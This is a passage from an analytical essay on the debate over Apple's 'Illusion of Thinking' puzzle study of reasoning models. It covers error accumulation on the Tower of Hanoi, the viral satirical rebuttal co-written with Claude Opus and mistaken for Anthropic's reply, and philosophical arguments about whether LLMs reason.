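Dellibarda Varela and colleagues emphasise another result, in which Gemini moved 100 pairs across. This is weaker evidence against Apple's finding than it seems, because the boat held four, which makes the puzzle easy even though the answer is long. The solver can repeat one round trip 98 times, taking two pairs over and bringing one back, and then take the last two pairs across, for a total of 197 crossings. The paper is also a little careless in describing puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having a broader range of solutions, since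 by its own rule they have none.

Blocks World had a smaller problem. Lawsen quotes the phrase "minimum sequence of moves" from Apple's prompt, but the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Finding a solution to this kind of puzzle is easy, but finding the shortest one can be very hard, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have faced a harder task than the one Apple scored. In the revised paper, the prompt appears without the word "minimum". Nobody has shown how much this mismatch affected the results.

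### Small errors adding up

Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73 percent of the time, however long the puzzle is, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a flawless list of n moves is 0.9973^n. That gives about 92 percent for the 31 moves of the five-disk Hanoi, 50 percent for the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle, and 6 percent for the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk one. The chance of solving the whole puzzle falls toward zero as disks are added, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

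Two choices in Apple's design make such a decline look sudden. The scoring is all or nothing, so a solution with one wrong move counts the same as one with a hundred. The horizontal axis shows the number of disks, and each added disk doubles the number of moves. In this example, accuracy falls from 71 percent at seven disks to 6 percent at ten, which is only three steps along the axis.

Apple's researchers tested a version of this objection, that unlucky random token choices caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes an LLM always pick the most probable token. The model still collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks, where it had scored 44.1 percent with the usual randomness.

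The experiment shows that random picks were not the main cause, but it does not rule out the broader objection, because the most probable token can also be wrong. A model that makes such an error once in a few hundred moves will still make it at temperature zero. In the Hanoi test, each disk count also has only one starting position, so a model without randomness should produce much the same answer every time, and 25 runs provide little more evidence than one.

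The position of the first error is better evidence against the simple calculation, because no fixed error rate fits both that position and Claude's results on the five-disk puzzle. With an error rate of 0.27 percent per move, half of the failed eight-disk attempts would get to about move 106 before going wrong. "The Illusion of Thinking" reports a typical first error near move 40. An error rate of about 1.7 percent per move would produce that, but it would give Claude only a 59 percent chance of solving the five-disk puzzle, which it solved almost every time.

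Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a fixed, independent error rate fits the data badly. They still attribute mistakes to accumulating error, but trace it to attention, the component of an LLM that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. In their account, attention is always slightly inaccurate, the inaccuracies build up as the text gets longer, and the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

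The two adjustable numbers in their formula are r, which reflects how noisy the model is, and q, which reflects how many plausible wrong tokens compete with the right one. Accuracy is the probability that the error stays below the threshold, where the error has q random parts that each grow in proportion to the task length c. When q is 2, accuracy is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve with the one for a fixed error rate, with both set to 50 percent accuracy at eight disks. The figures illustrate the formulas and are not measurements of any model.

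| Disks | Moves | Fixed error rate | Accumulating error, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

Accuracy now stays nearly perfect on short puzzles and then drops steeply, which is closer to what Apple saw.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, always using ten disks and varying how many moves they asked for. This design is cleaner than Apple's because it separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move's number in binary and finds the rightmost 1, whose position from the right gives the disk. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third disk moves. DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini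 2.5 models still lost accuracy as the number of moves grew, roughly along the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the cause is accumulated error, not a failure of reasoning, because the models only had to follow the rule they were given.

That conclusion is plausible, but the fit doesn't prove it. A curve with two adjustable numbers can follow many gradual declines, and a variant with a different rate of growth fitted about as well. The formula failed completely on ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

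The experiment does help explain why Apple's models gained nothing from having the algorithm in the prompt. An algorithm doesn't shorten the list, so a model that gives up on long lists, or makes a mistake somewhere along them, should fail at about the same size with or without it. Stopping early may therefore well explain the result. Hongsup Shin (2025), writing for the Austin ML Journal Club, accepts that "can't solve" differs from "I will stop here", but argues that stopping early does not explain it.

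The second test in which Apple gave the model pseudocode used Checker Jumping. The procedure was to try each possible move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

Accumulated error explains much less of the failure on short puzzles, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. To solve even one in 25 of the 11-move River Crossing puzzles, a model needs to get only about 75 percent of its moves right. To solve the same share of Checker Jumping puzzles with four checkers of each colour, which take 24 moves, it needs about 87 percent. A model that falls below those rates makes errors too often for them to be rare slips in a procedure it otherwise follows.

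### Which parts of the result survive

The results for Hanoi above 12 disks and for River Crossing above five pairs are invalid, and Apple's team has withdrawn both. But the collapse on Hanoi at around eight to ten disks is real. Other groups have found much the same thing with different models and prompts, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still found it in most of the newer models it covered. One of these models working alone is likely to fail when it has to produce a long, exact list of moves.

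The Hanoi collapse is weak evidence that the models could not work out how to solve the puzzle. Past eight disks, Claude and R1 often abandoned the task, and when models did try, errors built up over hundreds of moves. Claude could state the correct algorithm and fail to carry it out in the same response. So the Hanoi curve mostly measures how reliably a model carries out a known procedure and whether it will print a very long answer.

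The better evidence for "cannot" comes from the small puzzles, which received far less attention. River Crossing with three pairs has a short solution, although the puzzle's wording matters and Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have handled puzzles of that kind. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour is probably the strongest case in the study. It can be solved in 24 moves, which take about 240 tokens to write out, and occasional slips cannot account for near-total failure over so few moves. None of the three objections explains this failure, and the re-runs by Dellibarda Varela, Igbinedion, Raju and their colleagues all left the puzzle out.

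## How AI developers replied, and the satirical rebuttal taken as real

No official statement about the study has come to light from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, whose models Apple tested, or from Google, which had no model in the study. An employee may have posted a reply that journalists missed. Even if nobody did, the silence is hard to interpret, because AI companies ignore most papers about their products, including ones they could easily answer.

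### Who did reply

Most of the early technical objections came from people outside these companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, collected posts by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, by Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, and by the pseudonymous X user Lisan al Gaib, who had rerun the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with Apple's prompts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also quoted Alexander Doria, whose real name is Pierre-Carl Langlais and who trains language models at the French startup Pleias. He suggested that these models may learn partial rules of thumb, which is more than simple pattern matching. This was his personal opinion, and Apple had not tested Pleias's models.

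Bryan argued in his post that developers train reasoning models to settle for an approximate answer when a full one would take too long, much as a person would if given five minutes for an hour's work. He wrote that staff inside the companies can let a model run for longer, and that it then does better on almost every kind of problem. If he is right, Apple partly measured a limit set for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't check this because they only have the public versions, but OpenAI or Anthropic could have run the eight-disk puzzle without that limit and published the scores.

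VentureBeat's reporter asked Apple's researchers on X and by email why they had not compared the models with people on the same puzzles, but had received no reply by the time the article came out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not replying to Apple's study in *The Gentle Singularity*, the source of his line about digital superintelligence. The essay mentions neither Apple nor the study. It can look like a reply because he published it when the argument about Apple's puzzles was at its height, on 10 June according to *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. He also wrote that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 "will take us very far", an optimism at odds with Apple's suggestion that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

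Commentators, rather than Altman himself, linked his essay to Apple's study. Information Age reported that he "still thought" superintelligence was close, which makes it sound as if he had considered the study and not changed his mind. RCR Wireless' *Bookmarks* column presented his essay, Apple's paper and Meta's spending on AI as three companies' positions on the same question. Marcus wrote, "If people like Sam Altman are sweating, it's because they should", but gave no sign that Altman was.

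An X user also quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company and no longer spoke for it, against people who were debating whether AI can truly think. Two days earlier, Sutskever had said in a speech at the University of Toronto that AI would one day do everything people can, because the brain is a biological computer. The quoted remarks don't concern Apple's puzzles.

### A joke on arXiv

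With no company speaking for itself, many people took a joke for Anthropic's answer.

Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, an American funder of research and charities. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he had Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model, write "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking". The joke was presumably that an AI model was defending AI models against the charge that they can't reason.

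Other people had a similar idea that week. One X user asked OpenAI's o3 to critique Apple's paper and remarked that it had done a decent job despite its inability to reason. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge also had o3 critique the paper, and then Altman's essay. Lawsen's version differed mainly in its form. It had an abstract, numbered equations and references, and he posted it on arXiv, a public archive where scientists share papers that moderators screen but do not peer-review.

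Lawsen's paper is dated 10 June, the same day as Altman's essay. Its first author is "C. Opus" of Anthropic and its second is "A. Lawsen" of Open Philanthropy. The acknowledgements thank two other AI models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and everyone who pointed out mismatched parentheses in an earlier draft. Lawsen evidently thought these details made it clear that the paper was a joke.

Several outlets treated the satirical rebuttal as a serious paper. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal". The same day, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025) correctly guessed that the co-author "C. Opus" might be Claude, but still reported the arguments in earnest. VentureBeat reported that an AI had co-written the paper and said its own staff were in no position to say Apple was wrong, but then used the rebuttal to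 advise companies that build on reasoning models. Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) credited the work to a "top boffin".

Nobody had hidden the AI co-author, and several reporters noticed it. They may have found the arguments convincing partly because they had already seen them elsewhere. Lisan al Gaib had posted on X, clearly in earnest, about output limits, in a thread that Lawsen's paper cites. VentureBeat observed that the paper included many criticisms from the wider machine-learning community.

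Some details changed in the retelling. In Lawsen's paper, the model stopped to avoid a long answer. 9to5Mac reported that it stopped "to save tokens," which fits the theory about output limits better than the paper's wording does.

The name "Anthropic" in the author list caused the most lasting confusion. James Blackman (2025), in *Anthropic fires back*, reported for RCR Wireless on 16 June that the company had hit back at Apple, and described a stand-off between "the LRM leader and the LRM laggard". Anthropic had taken no part in it. When Blackman learned this, he added a correction and an asterisk after the company's name in the headline, but left much of the text as it was, with "Anthropic" now in quotation marks. The corrected article still wrongly stated that Apple had tested Claude Opus, when it had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also stated that six people cannot cross the river in a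 boat for three, but they can, and the puzzle only becomes impossible at six pairs, or twelve people.

AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* also credited the response to "the makers of Claude", although Claude itself had more or less written it. The article's writer remarked that the response would be even more impressive if the model had written it.

### The errors and the confession

Readers who checked the arithmetic found errors. The original rebuttal assumes that a model rewrites its whole list of moves after every move, and it also misapplies its own formula. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the formula allows six disks at most, but the rebuttal gives "7 – 8". For o3-mini, with 100,000 tokens, the formula allows seven disks, but the rebuttal gives eight. Both mistakes bring the theoretical limit closer to where the models Apple tested actually failed. Apple's results also gave careful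 readers reason to doubt the formula, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solved the eight-disk puzzle, which the formula makes impossible.

Even the reference list has a mistake, giving Apple's June study the arXiv number of DeepSeek's paper on R1. arXiv numbers begin with the year and month of posting, and this one is from January 2025.

Within about a week, Lawsen had explained himself in an essay, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. The Decoder quotes him as calling the experience of going viral "kind of scary". He had intended the paper as obvious satire, but specialists could not tell it from serious submissions. He seems to have been most troubled when a working researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly have to read submissions of about this quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Tim Kellogg's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent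 paper went viral*.

Lawsen then corrected the paper. In the new version, he no longer lists Claude as an author, admits the errors and moves the original token calculation to an appendix.

Marcus called the paper a "Sokal-hoax style joke". In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical article published in a cultural studies journal to show that its editors would print it. The comparison is only partly apt, because Sokal set out to fool people and Lawsen says he did not. Marcus also complained, correctly, that people were still sharing the paper as if it were real. On 21 June, Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reported on a further paper, with one more "illusion" in its title, whose abstract called Opus and Lawsen's work a "compelling critique".

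The mistake lasted until at least 20 November, when Shin published his journal club's discussion of the Apple study and attributed the rebuttal to Anthropic researchers. Six days later he added a correction and an apology, after a colleague at Anthropic told him about the satire. This was more than five months after the joke appeared and nearly as long after Lawsen explained it.

### Joking and being right

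Lawsen's arguments are not false just because he was joking. He was right that the larger River Crossing puzzles have no solution. His calculation about the Tower of Hanoi was wrong, however, and neither argument refutes the whole study.

People on both sides accepted or rejected the rebuttal as a whole. Those who shared it as a refutation treated its one solid discovery, that some of the puzzles in Apple's test were impossible, as a reason to trust the rest. Some of those who enjoyed its exposure dismissed it because it was a joke. Marcus had answered its argument about output limits on the merits before he knew where it came from. But neither of his follow-ups mentions the impossible puzzles, so a reader who learned from him only that the most popular reply was "an error-ridden joke" would not have known that Apple's test contained any. Kellogg said in a single post that the rebuttal was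 a joke and that it had found real problems. Shin said the same, and added that he should have checked the source.

The origin of Lawsen's paper matters more for its experiment than for its River Crossing argument, which anyone can check with a pencil. The paper claims "very high accuracy" for several models that were asked to write a program for the 15-disk Hanoi, but it gives no scores or number of runs, and it acknowledges in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials. Readers therefore have to trust whoever ran the test. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that the change of format had "eliminated the collapse entirely". The accuracy claim is believable, because models write this kind of program easily, but a joke paper without numbers is poor evidence for it.

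### The intern, the company and the critic

The personal arguments surrounding the study are also easier to assess when readers separate arguments they can check from reports they have to trust.

One objection was that an intern had written the paper. The first author, Parshin Shojaee, was an intern, but the objection infuriated Marcus. He replied that she was a third-year doctoral student with papers at leading conferences and that she shared the lead with Iman Mirzadeh, who has a PhD. He added that four of the six authors have PhDs, including Samy Bengio, a well-known machine-learning researcher. Many fields list the most junior author first. Finally, he argued that only the quality of the work counts, citing Alfred Sturtevant, who invented gene maps as an undergraduate.

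That last point is sufficient, and the others rather undercut it. If credentials don't matter, four PhDs are no better an argument than one internship. The PhDs also didn't prevent the River Crossing error, which all six authors missed.

A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post made a more careful version of the objection, arguing that when a paper is an intern's project posted before peer review, people in the field can tell roughly how much effort and money went into it. The reader added that large companies put out dozens of such papers a month, many of them speculative and not necessarily in line with what the company believes. None of this shows whether the models solved the puzzles. People who believed the study because it came from Apple and people who dismissed it because an intern led it were both judging it by its source.

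Some critics attributed the study to Apple's weak position in AI. Information Age noted that Apple had no publicly available reasoning model, and Tech Brew noted that it had no flagship model to compete with Google's and OpenAI's. One critic quoted by VentureBeat suggested that the company was trying to lower expectations by showing that everyone else's AI was fake. Everyday AI's *Apple’s Weaponized Research* made the accusation in its title. Another of Mowshowitz's readers made it in a comic sketch in which Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, despairs over Siri until a subordinate remembers that they have a study.

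Nobody produced evidence that Apple had ordered or shaped the study. The facts support a more charitable reading equally well, because Apple sold no reasoning model and so had no product of its own to protect when testing other companies' models. The firms that sold such models had a far more direct interest in seeing them do well.

A corporate motive could have influenced the team's choices, such as which puzzles to use, whether to allow tools, or what to call the paper. But models also failed at the Tower of Hanoi when researchers unconnected to Apple tested them, and Apple's motives can't explain that. The suspicion therefore applies mostly to how the team presented its results. Mowshowitz thought the experiments were fine as far as they went, and he blamed the abstract more than the press for the misleading story. Even an inflated abstract is weak evidence of a corporate plot, because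 the team might well have written the same one at a university. The reader who commented on intern projects also observed that machine-learning researchers routinely make the largest claims they can for their work, and that experienced readers skip those parts.

Marcus had a reputation at stake and was open about it. In his first essay he wrote that Apple's paper strengthened his own critique, and he signed the follow-up as author of two earlier works that "anticipated the correct results". He also counted it as a vindication when models that failed the puzzles could solve them by writing code. His view predicts both outcomes, even though they seem to conflict, because he has long argued that neural networks need to work together with conventional programs.

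Predicting the result doesn't count against him, and it is to his credit if the prediction was specific enough. But his approval is weak evidence of the study's quality, because he would probably have welcomed almost any study that reached this conclusion. His arguments can be judged separately from his record. For example, anyone can calculate whether 255 moves fit well within the output limit, as he says they do.

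Marcus was less careful about other people's motives. He objected to the remarks about Shojaee because they attacked the person instead of the work. But in his next post he described those who disagreed with him as trying to "save face" and to "cope", and he took the lack of a convincing reply to his essay as a sign that the "hypesters" had none. They may have had none, but they may also have been busy or thought they had already replied.

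Ruben Hassid, who wrote the viral post announcing that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all," had a financial interest that would have favored the opposite view. According to VentureBeat, he is the creator of EasyGen, a tool that uses a language model to write people's LinkedIn posts.

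## The argument that the models cannot really reason

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran their own versions of two of the Apple puzzles and concluded that the dispute may come down to "a philosophical or cognitive-level debate about what constitutes reasoning". They are partly right, because people used "reasoning" to mean several abilities, and the puzzles measure some of these much better than others. But agreeing on a definition would not settle whether the models have a general method for these puzzles and apply it badly, or have no such method.

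### Four meanings of "reasoning"

In this argument the word has stood for at least four things:

- Solving in steps: reaching a correct answer by way of intermediate steps.
- Reliable execution: carrying out a known rule without error, however long that takes.
- Finding a method: working out how to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.
- Working that produces the answer: writing out steps that bring the answer about, as opposed to text that merely comes before it.

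A person can follow a procedure accurately without understanding why it works, or understand it and still make mistakes. A clerk may add columns of figures all day without an error and have no idea why carrying works, and a good mathematician may be bad at long sums.

Apple's small and medium-sized puzzles test whether models can solve a problem in steps, and the models mostly passed. If that is what reasoning means, the study is evidence that they do reason, and the viral claim that they "don't actually reason at all" is wrong. The large Tower of Hanoi puzzles mainly test reliable execution, because the models can already state the method. River Crossing and Checker Jumping come closest to testing whether a model can find a method, although both are old puzzles with published solutions.

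Accuracy scores cannot show whether the steps a model writes out produce its answer. Apple's team checked the solutions that appeared in Claude's written steps, but did not alter those steps to see whether the answer changed.

### The sceptical argument

Spelled out, the case against the models goes roughly like this:

1. A reasoner that has a general procedure for a puzzle applies it at any size.
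2. The models fail beyond a certain size.
3. So the models have no general procedure.
4. So their success on small puzzles is pattern matching.

If the claims about reasoners and about failure are both true, it follows that the models have no general procedure. Concluding that they are pattern matching requires a further assumption, that a model without a general procedure can only be matching patterns. *The Illusion of Thinking* presents the same two options in its introduction, which asks whether the models are capable of general reasoning or rely on "different forms of pattern matching". 9to5Mac skipped most of these steps. Its writer described the models' collapse on Hanoi and their failure to benefit from the algorithm, then continued, "In other words, they aren't reasoning".

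Marcus bases the argument on his long-standing claim that neural networks are poor at out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning success on problems outside the range of their training examples. In 1998 he showed that multilayer perceptrons, which he calls the ancestors of LLMs, failed in this way on simple mathematics and sentence prediction. A year later he published an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the networks of the time could not. He applies the same claim to Apple's puzzles, writing that a correct four-disk answer can "seduce you" into believing that the system has built a general solution.

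The theory predicts that models will fail once puzzles get large enough, and they did. But it is hard to test on these models because outsiders cannot see the training text and so cannot tell where the range ends. They risk drawing the boundary wherever the model happened to fail. Long, exact lists of moves are also rare in ordinary text, so failures caused by length and failures caused by unfamiliarity will often occur on the same puzzles.

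The River Crossing result is the better evidence for Marcus's argument. Models did much better when the puzzle used its familiar names. Changing "missionaries" to "actors" does not change the logic or the 11 moves, so the length of the solution cannot explain the difference.

### What happened when the prompt contained the algorithm

The experiment that gives the sceptics most support began with the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's researchers added pseudocode, a program written in half-English, to the usual prompt. It set out the standard method of moving the smaller disks aside, moving the largest and putting the others back on top, and a note reminded the model to keep track of which disk was on top of each peg. The team expected this to help, because discovering a method should take far more computation than following one. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same number of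 disks. (Goedecke, reading the June version, thought that some model had gained one disk, which he did not count as a substantial effect.)

Apple's Iman Mirzadeh relied on this result in his message to Marcus. He wrote that the study was "not just about 'solving' the puzzle", since the model did no better when it only had to follow the steps it was given. He then wrote that the models' process is "not logical and intelligent". Someone who cannot find the Hanoi solution may simply be bad at puzzles, but failing even with the instructions looks like a deeper problem.

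Goedecke answered the Hanoi version of this argument by pointing out that the algorithm appears many times in the training data, so including it in the prompt gave the models no new information. If they already knew the algorithm and failed for another reason, giving it to them again would not help.

To address the objection, Apple's team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping for the revision of *The Illusion of Thinking*. This puzzle needs fewer moves and seems to be less familiar, so the pseudocode should have helped if familiarity explained the Hanoi result. The researchers again found no meaningful improvement and inferred "a more fundamental failure mode".

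But the Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode only describes a search by trial and error, with no rule for choosing between moves.

The checker puzzle can be solved without any search. In any position, red has at most one legal move. If the checker just left of the gap is red, it can slide into the gap, and if it is blue, a red checker directly behind it can jump over it. The same is true for blue from the other side. So the only decision is which colour moves next, and a shortest solution follows a fixed pattern. With four checkers of each colour, the pattern is one red move, two blue, three red, four blue, four red, four blue, three red, two blue and one red, for a total of 24.

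Apple's prompt did not include that pattern. The Checker Jumping result therefore shows that the models still failed when given a description of a search, which is much weaker evidence against them than a failure to follow step-by-step instructions. The abstract's statement that the models "fail to use explicit algorithms" is well supported only for Hanoi. Even there, the prompt allowed the model to use the pseudocode but did not require it, and the accuracy figures do not show how often a model tried.

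The Hanoi result also counts against the view that the models failed because they had never learned the algorithm. If that were the reason, supplying the algorithm should have helped. It did not, so the trouble seems to lie in carrying out the procedure. Sceptics who define reasoning as reliable execution can cite this result in support, but those who think the models merely lack the right method cannot.

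### Whether a general procedure has to work at every size

Suppose a woman explains the Tower of Hanoi rule correctly, then starts solving the puzzle with eight disks. She makes 89 correct moves. On move 90, she loses concentration and puts disk 2 on the smaller disk 1, which is illegal, instead of moving it to the correct peg. She would score zero in Apple's simulator, the same as a person who had moved disks at random from the start, though hardly anyone would conclude that she doesn't know the rule.

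Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms so that they apply to machines without assuming a mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

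A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers readily suspect LLMs of performing well without competence but almost never consider that a competent model might perform badly. They call treating every failure as a missing ability "auxiliary oversight", after the auxiliary factors that can spoil a performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that neither a failed test nor a single success proves whether a capacity is present.

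One kind of auxiliary factor is an extra demand that the test makes. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. One group of researchers found that LLMs matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. A second group used a shuffled alphabet, found that the models did much worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting places in the alphabet, which LLMs do badly for unrelated reasons. The argument over Hanoi is similar, because keeping track of eight disks for 255 moves may be either part of reasoning about the puzzle or a separate demand.

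A model can also fail a problem because it has too few thinking tokens, even though it could solve the problem with more. A shortage of tokens explains Apple's results poorly, though, because the models mostly had plenty left.

Millière and Rathkopf's most telling example is a network trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers examined the network's internals and found that it had formed a general method while it was still getting new sums wrong. Answers it had memorised earlier were interfering, and its accuracy recovered once training had removed them. So a system can contain a general procedure and still fail, which the sceptical argument's opening claim rules out. However, this network was trained on one narrow task, and the example doesn't establish that Claude or DeepSeek-R1 contains a general procedure for the Tower of Hanoi.

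A reasoner with a general procedure applies it at any size unless something else gets in the way, so failure alone does not prove that a model lacks such a procedure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on arguments against LLM minds, gives a sensible rule for such cases. We may infer that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of its failure is compatible with its having that ability. There are such explanations for the Tower of Hanoi failures above eight disks, since models stopped listing the moves or made errors that accumulated. Neither explains much of the failure on Checker Jumping puzzles that take 24 moves.

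The weakness of this defence is that any failure can be blamed on an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf limit this by counting a failure as auxiliary only if it comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes. A trained habit of cutting long answers short plausibly qualifies. The accumulating inaccuracy in attention that Raju and Netrapalli proposed arguably does not, because the model also relies on attention to solve the short puzzles. By that strict standard, a model whose attention becomes inaccurate after a few hundred moves has a limited competence, even though Raju and Netrapalli deny that its failure is one of reasoning.

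*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of the same gap. It argues that LLMs can perfectly explain principles that they cannot reliably execute, because knowing about a procedure and running it depend on separate pathways in the network. The title uses "competence" to mean the ability to execute, which is not how Chomsky used it, so the disagreement with Millière and Rathkopf looks larger than it is. Both sides accept that a model may state a rule and then fail to follow it, but they disagree about how much weight to give its ability to state the rule.

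The comparison with the woman overstates the case for the models on that point. People who can explain the Hanoi rule in their own words can nearly always follow it for a while, so her explanation is good evidence that she knows the rule. A model's correct explanation is much weaker evidence, because the model may have seen thousands of explanations of the rule and could reproduce one without being able to use it.

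### Whether the puzzles test reasoning at all

Goedecke objects that the puzzles test the ability to follow an algorithm step by step, which computers are good at, more than the kind of thinking that mathematics problems require. Developers trained these models on mathematics and code and had little reason to train them on toy puzzles. He compares the study to judging progress in language models by the Petrarchan sonnets they write.

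He also thinks the puzzle tests a different skill once it has more than about eight disks. He gave DeepSeek-R1 some of Apple's prompts and read its reasoning. With ten disks, the model calculated that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them by hand was impossible, and began looking for a shortcut. He argues that inventing a way to avoid the sequence of moves is a much harder problem than working through it, so a single curve from one disk to ten combines the results of two different tests.

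Finally, Goedecke argues that a limit on the models' reasoning would not show that they cannot reason. "Reasoning for ten steps is still reasoning", he writes, even for someone who struggles with the eleventh. Mowshowitz similarly complains that people were calling a failure to execute every step an inability to reason.

If reasoning means solving in steps, this is clearly correct, and it refutes the claim that the models do not reason at all. It does not answer sceptics who care about reliability, or explain why models failed some short puzzles, as Goedecke came to accept. He wrote in a later note on his post that the best counterargument from readers was that he had focused on the Tower of Hanoi, when models had failed other puzzles after far fewer steps.

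### Whether the alternative is pattern matching

Sceptics argue that if the models have no general procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, their successes are pattern matching. The researcher who reran the Hanoi test in June 2025 rejected this inference because it assumes that a system either can reason fully or cannot reason at all.

People catch balls without solving the equations of motion, and mathematicians work largely by intuition rather than formal proof. Anyone with limited time relies on rules of thumb that have worked before. A learner might memorise a few cases, then pick up shallow rules, then deeper ones that apply to more cases, without any point at which memorising stops and reasoning starts. On this view, the useful question is how widely a model's rules of thumb apply.

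That seems right, but a sceptic can accept it and keep most of the criticism. On three-pair River Crossing with the unfamiliar names, Claude got through about four moves using rules of thumb.

Kambhampati, Marcus's fellow sceptic, holds a position in between. In the message that Marcus quoted, he described reasoning models as learning to "approximate the unfolding of an algorithm" over longer and longer stretches. Such a system would do well on problems of moderate length, then do worse as the problems got longer. It would neither have a single reliable procedure nor merely retrieve stored answers. This explanation fits the Hanoi curve about as well as any other that was proposed.

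Stored answers could explain some of the models' successes on small puzzles. The seven-move solution for three disks was in Apple's prompt, and longer solutions are surely online. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish this kind of recall from competence. A system that looks up sums in a giant table is not competent at addition, because it cannot do any sum the table leaves out. They do count a network that has learned a general way of adding, even if its way is nothing like ours, and they call rejecting it because of that difference "mechanistic chauvinism".

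Raju and Netrapalli numbered the disks randomly, so a memorised list would not have worked, yet the models followed the supplied rule correctly over shorter stretches. The claim that "they just memorise patterns" is therefore false of those models on that task, at least if memorising means looking up answers.

Philosophers disagree about whether what these models do should be called reasoning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model which writes out steps, tests them and revises them is doing a real if limited form of reasoning, though they do not claim that it understands the subject. They expect this reasoning to be brittle because the model lacks common sense and any grounding in the world, so failures like those Apple reported are consistent with their view.

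Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager suggest in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that if LLMs think at all, they probably do so only by association, with one idea leading to the next without rationally following from it. Pattern matching might then be how the models think, in which case it would not prove that they don't. But association is very different from the logical process that Mirzadeh was looking for.

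### Whether the written working is the reasoning

Mirzadeh based his verdict on "what we observe from their thoughts", meaning the text that the models write before they answer. His inference works only if that text is a fair record of how the models reach their answers, and Kambhampati has argued for several years that it is not.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically reward a model for a correct final answer and ignore the steps. Phrases like "aha" and "wait a minute" in those steps resemble human writing because the models learned from it. The paper asks whether the written steps lead logically to the answer in a way a reader could follow. It sets aside whether the process resembles human reasoning, which it considers too hard to define.

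The main evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), which trained models on maze problems together with the step-by-step record of A*, a standard search program, so that a computer could check every step a model later wrote. The models often reached a correct path after invalid steps. The study then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the maze in question. It reports that these models did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on mazes unlike the training ones.

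Accuracy was high with only correct records or only swapped ones, but dipped when the group mixed the two. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training text, regardless of what the pattern means.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that models give better answers when they write something first. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that intermediate tokens let an LLM solve sequential problems that it cannot solve in one go, and studies of model internals in which models drew information from the earlier steps. Together with the maze results, this evidence suggests that the written steps can help cause an answer in a different way than a reader would suppose.

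It is uncertain how far the maze results apply to Claude or R1, because they come from models that the group trained for the purpose. Much of the other evidence in the position paper is also the group's own. Hanoi may be a special case too. Each move depends on where the earlier moves left the disks, so it is hard to believe that a model would do just as well on the 51st move if its first 50 were replaced with somebody else's.

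Some results still hint at a gap between the working and the answers of the models Apple tested. The researcher who reran the Hanoi test found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a correct River Crossing answer even when their working had not reached one, presumably from memory. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that reasoning models on average got further into a solution before their first error than standard models did. But on puzzles where the accuracy of both kinds had collapsed, the standard models occasionally got further without the long working.

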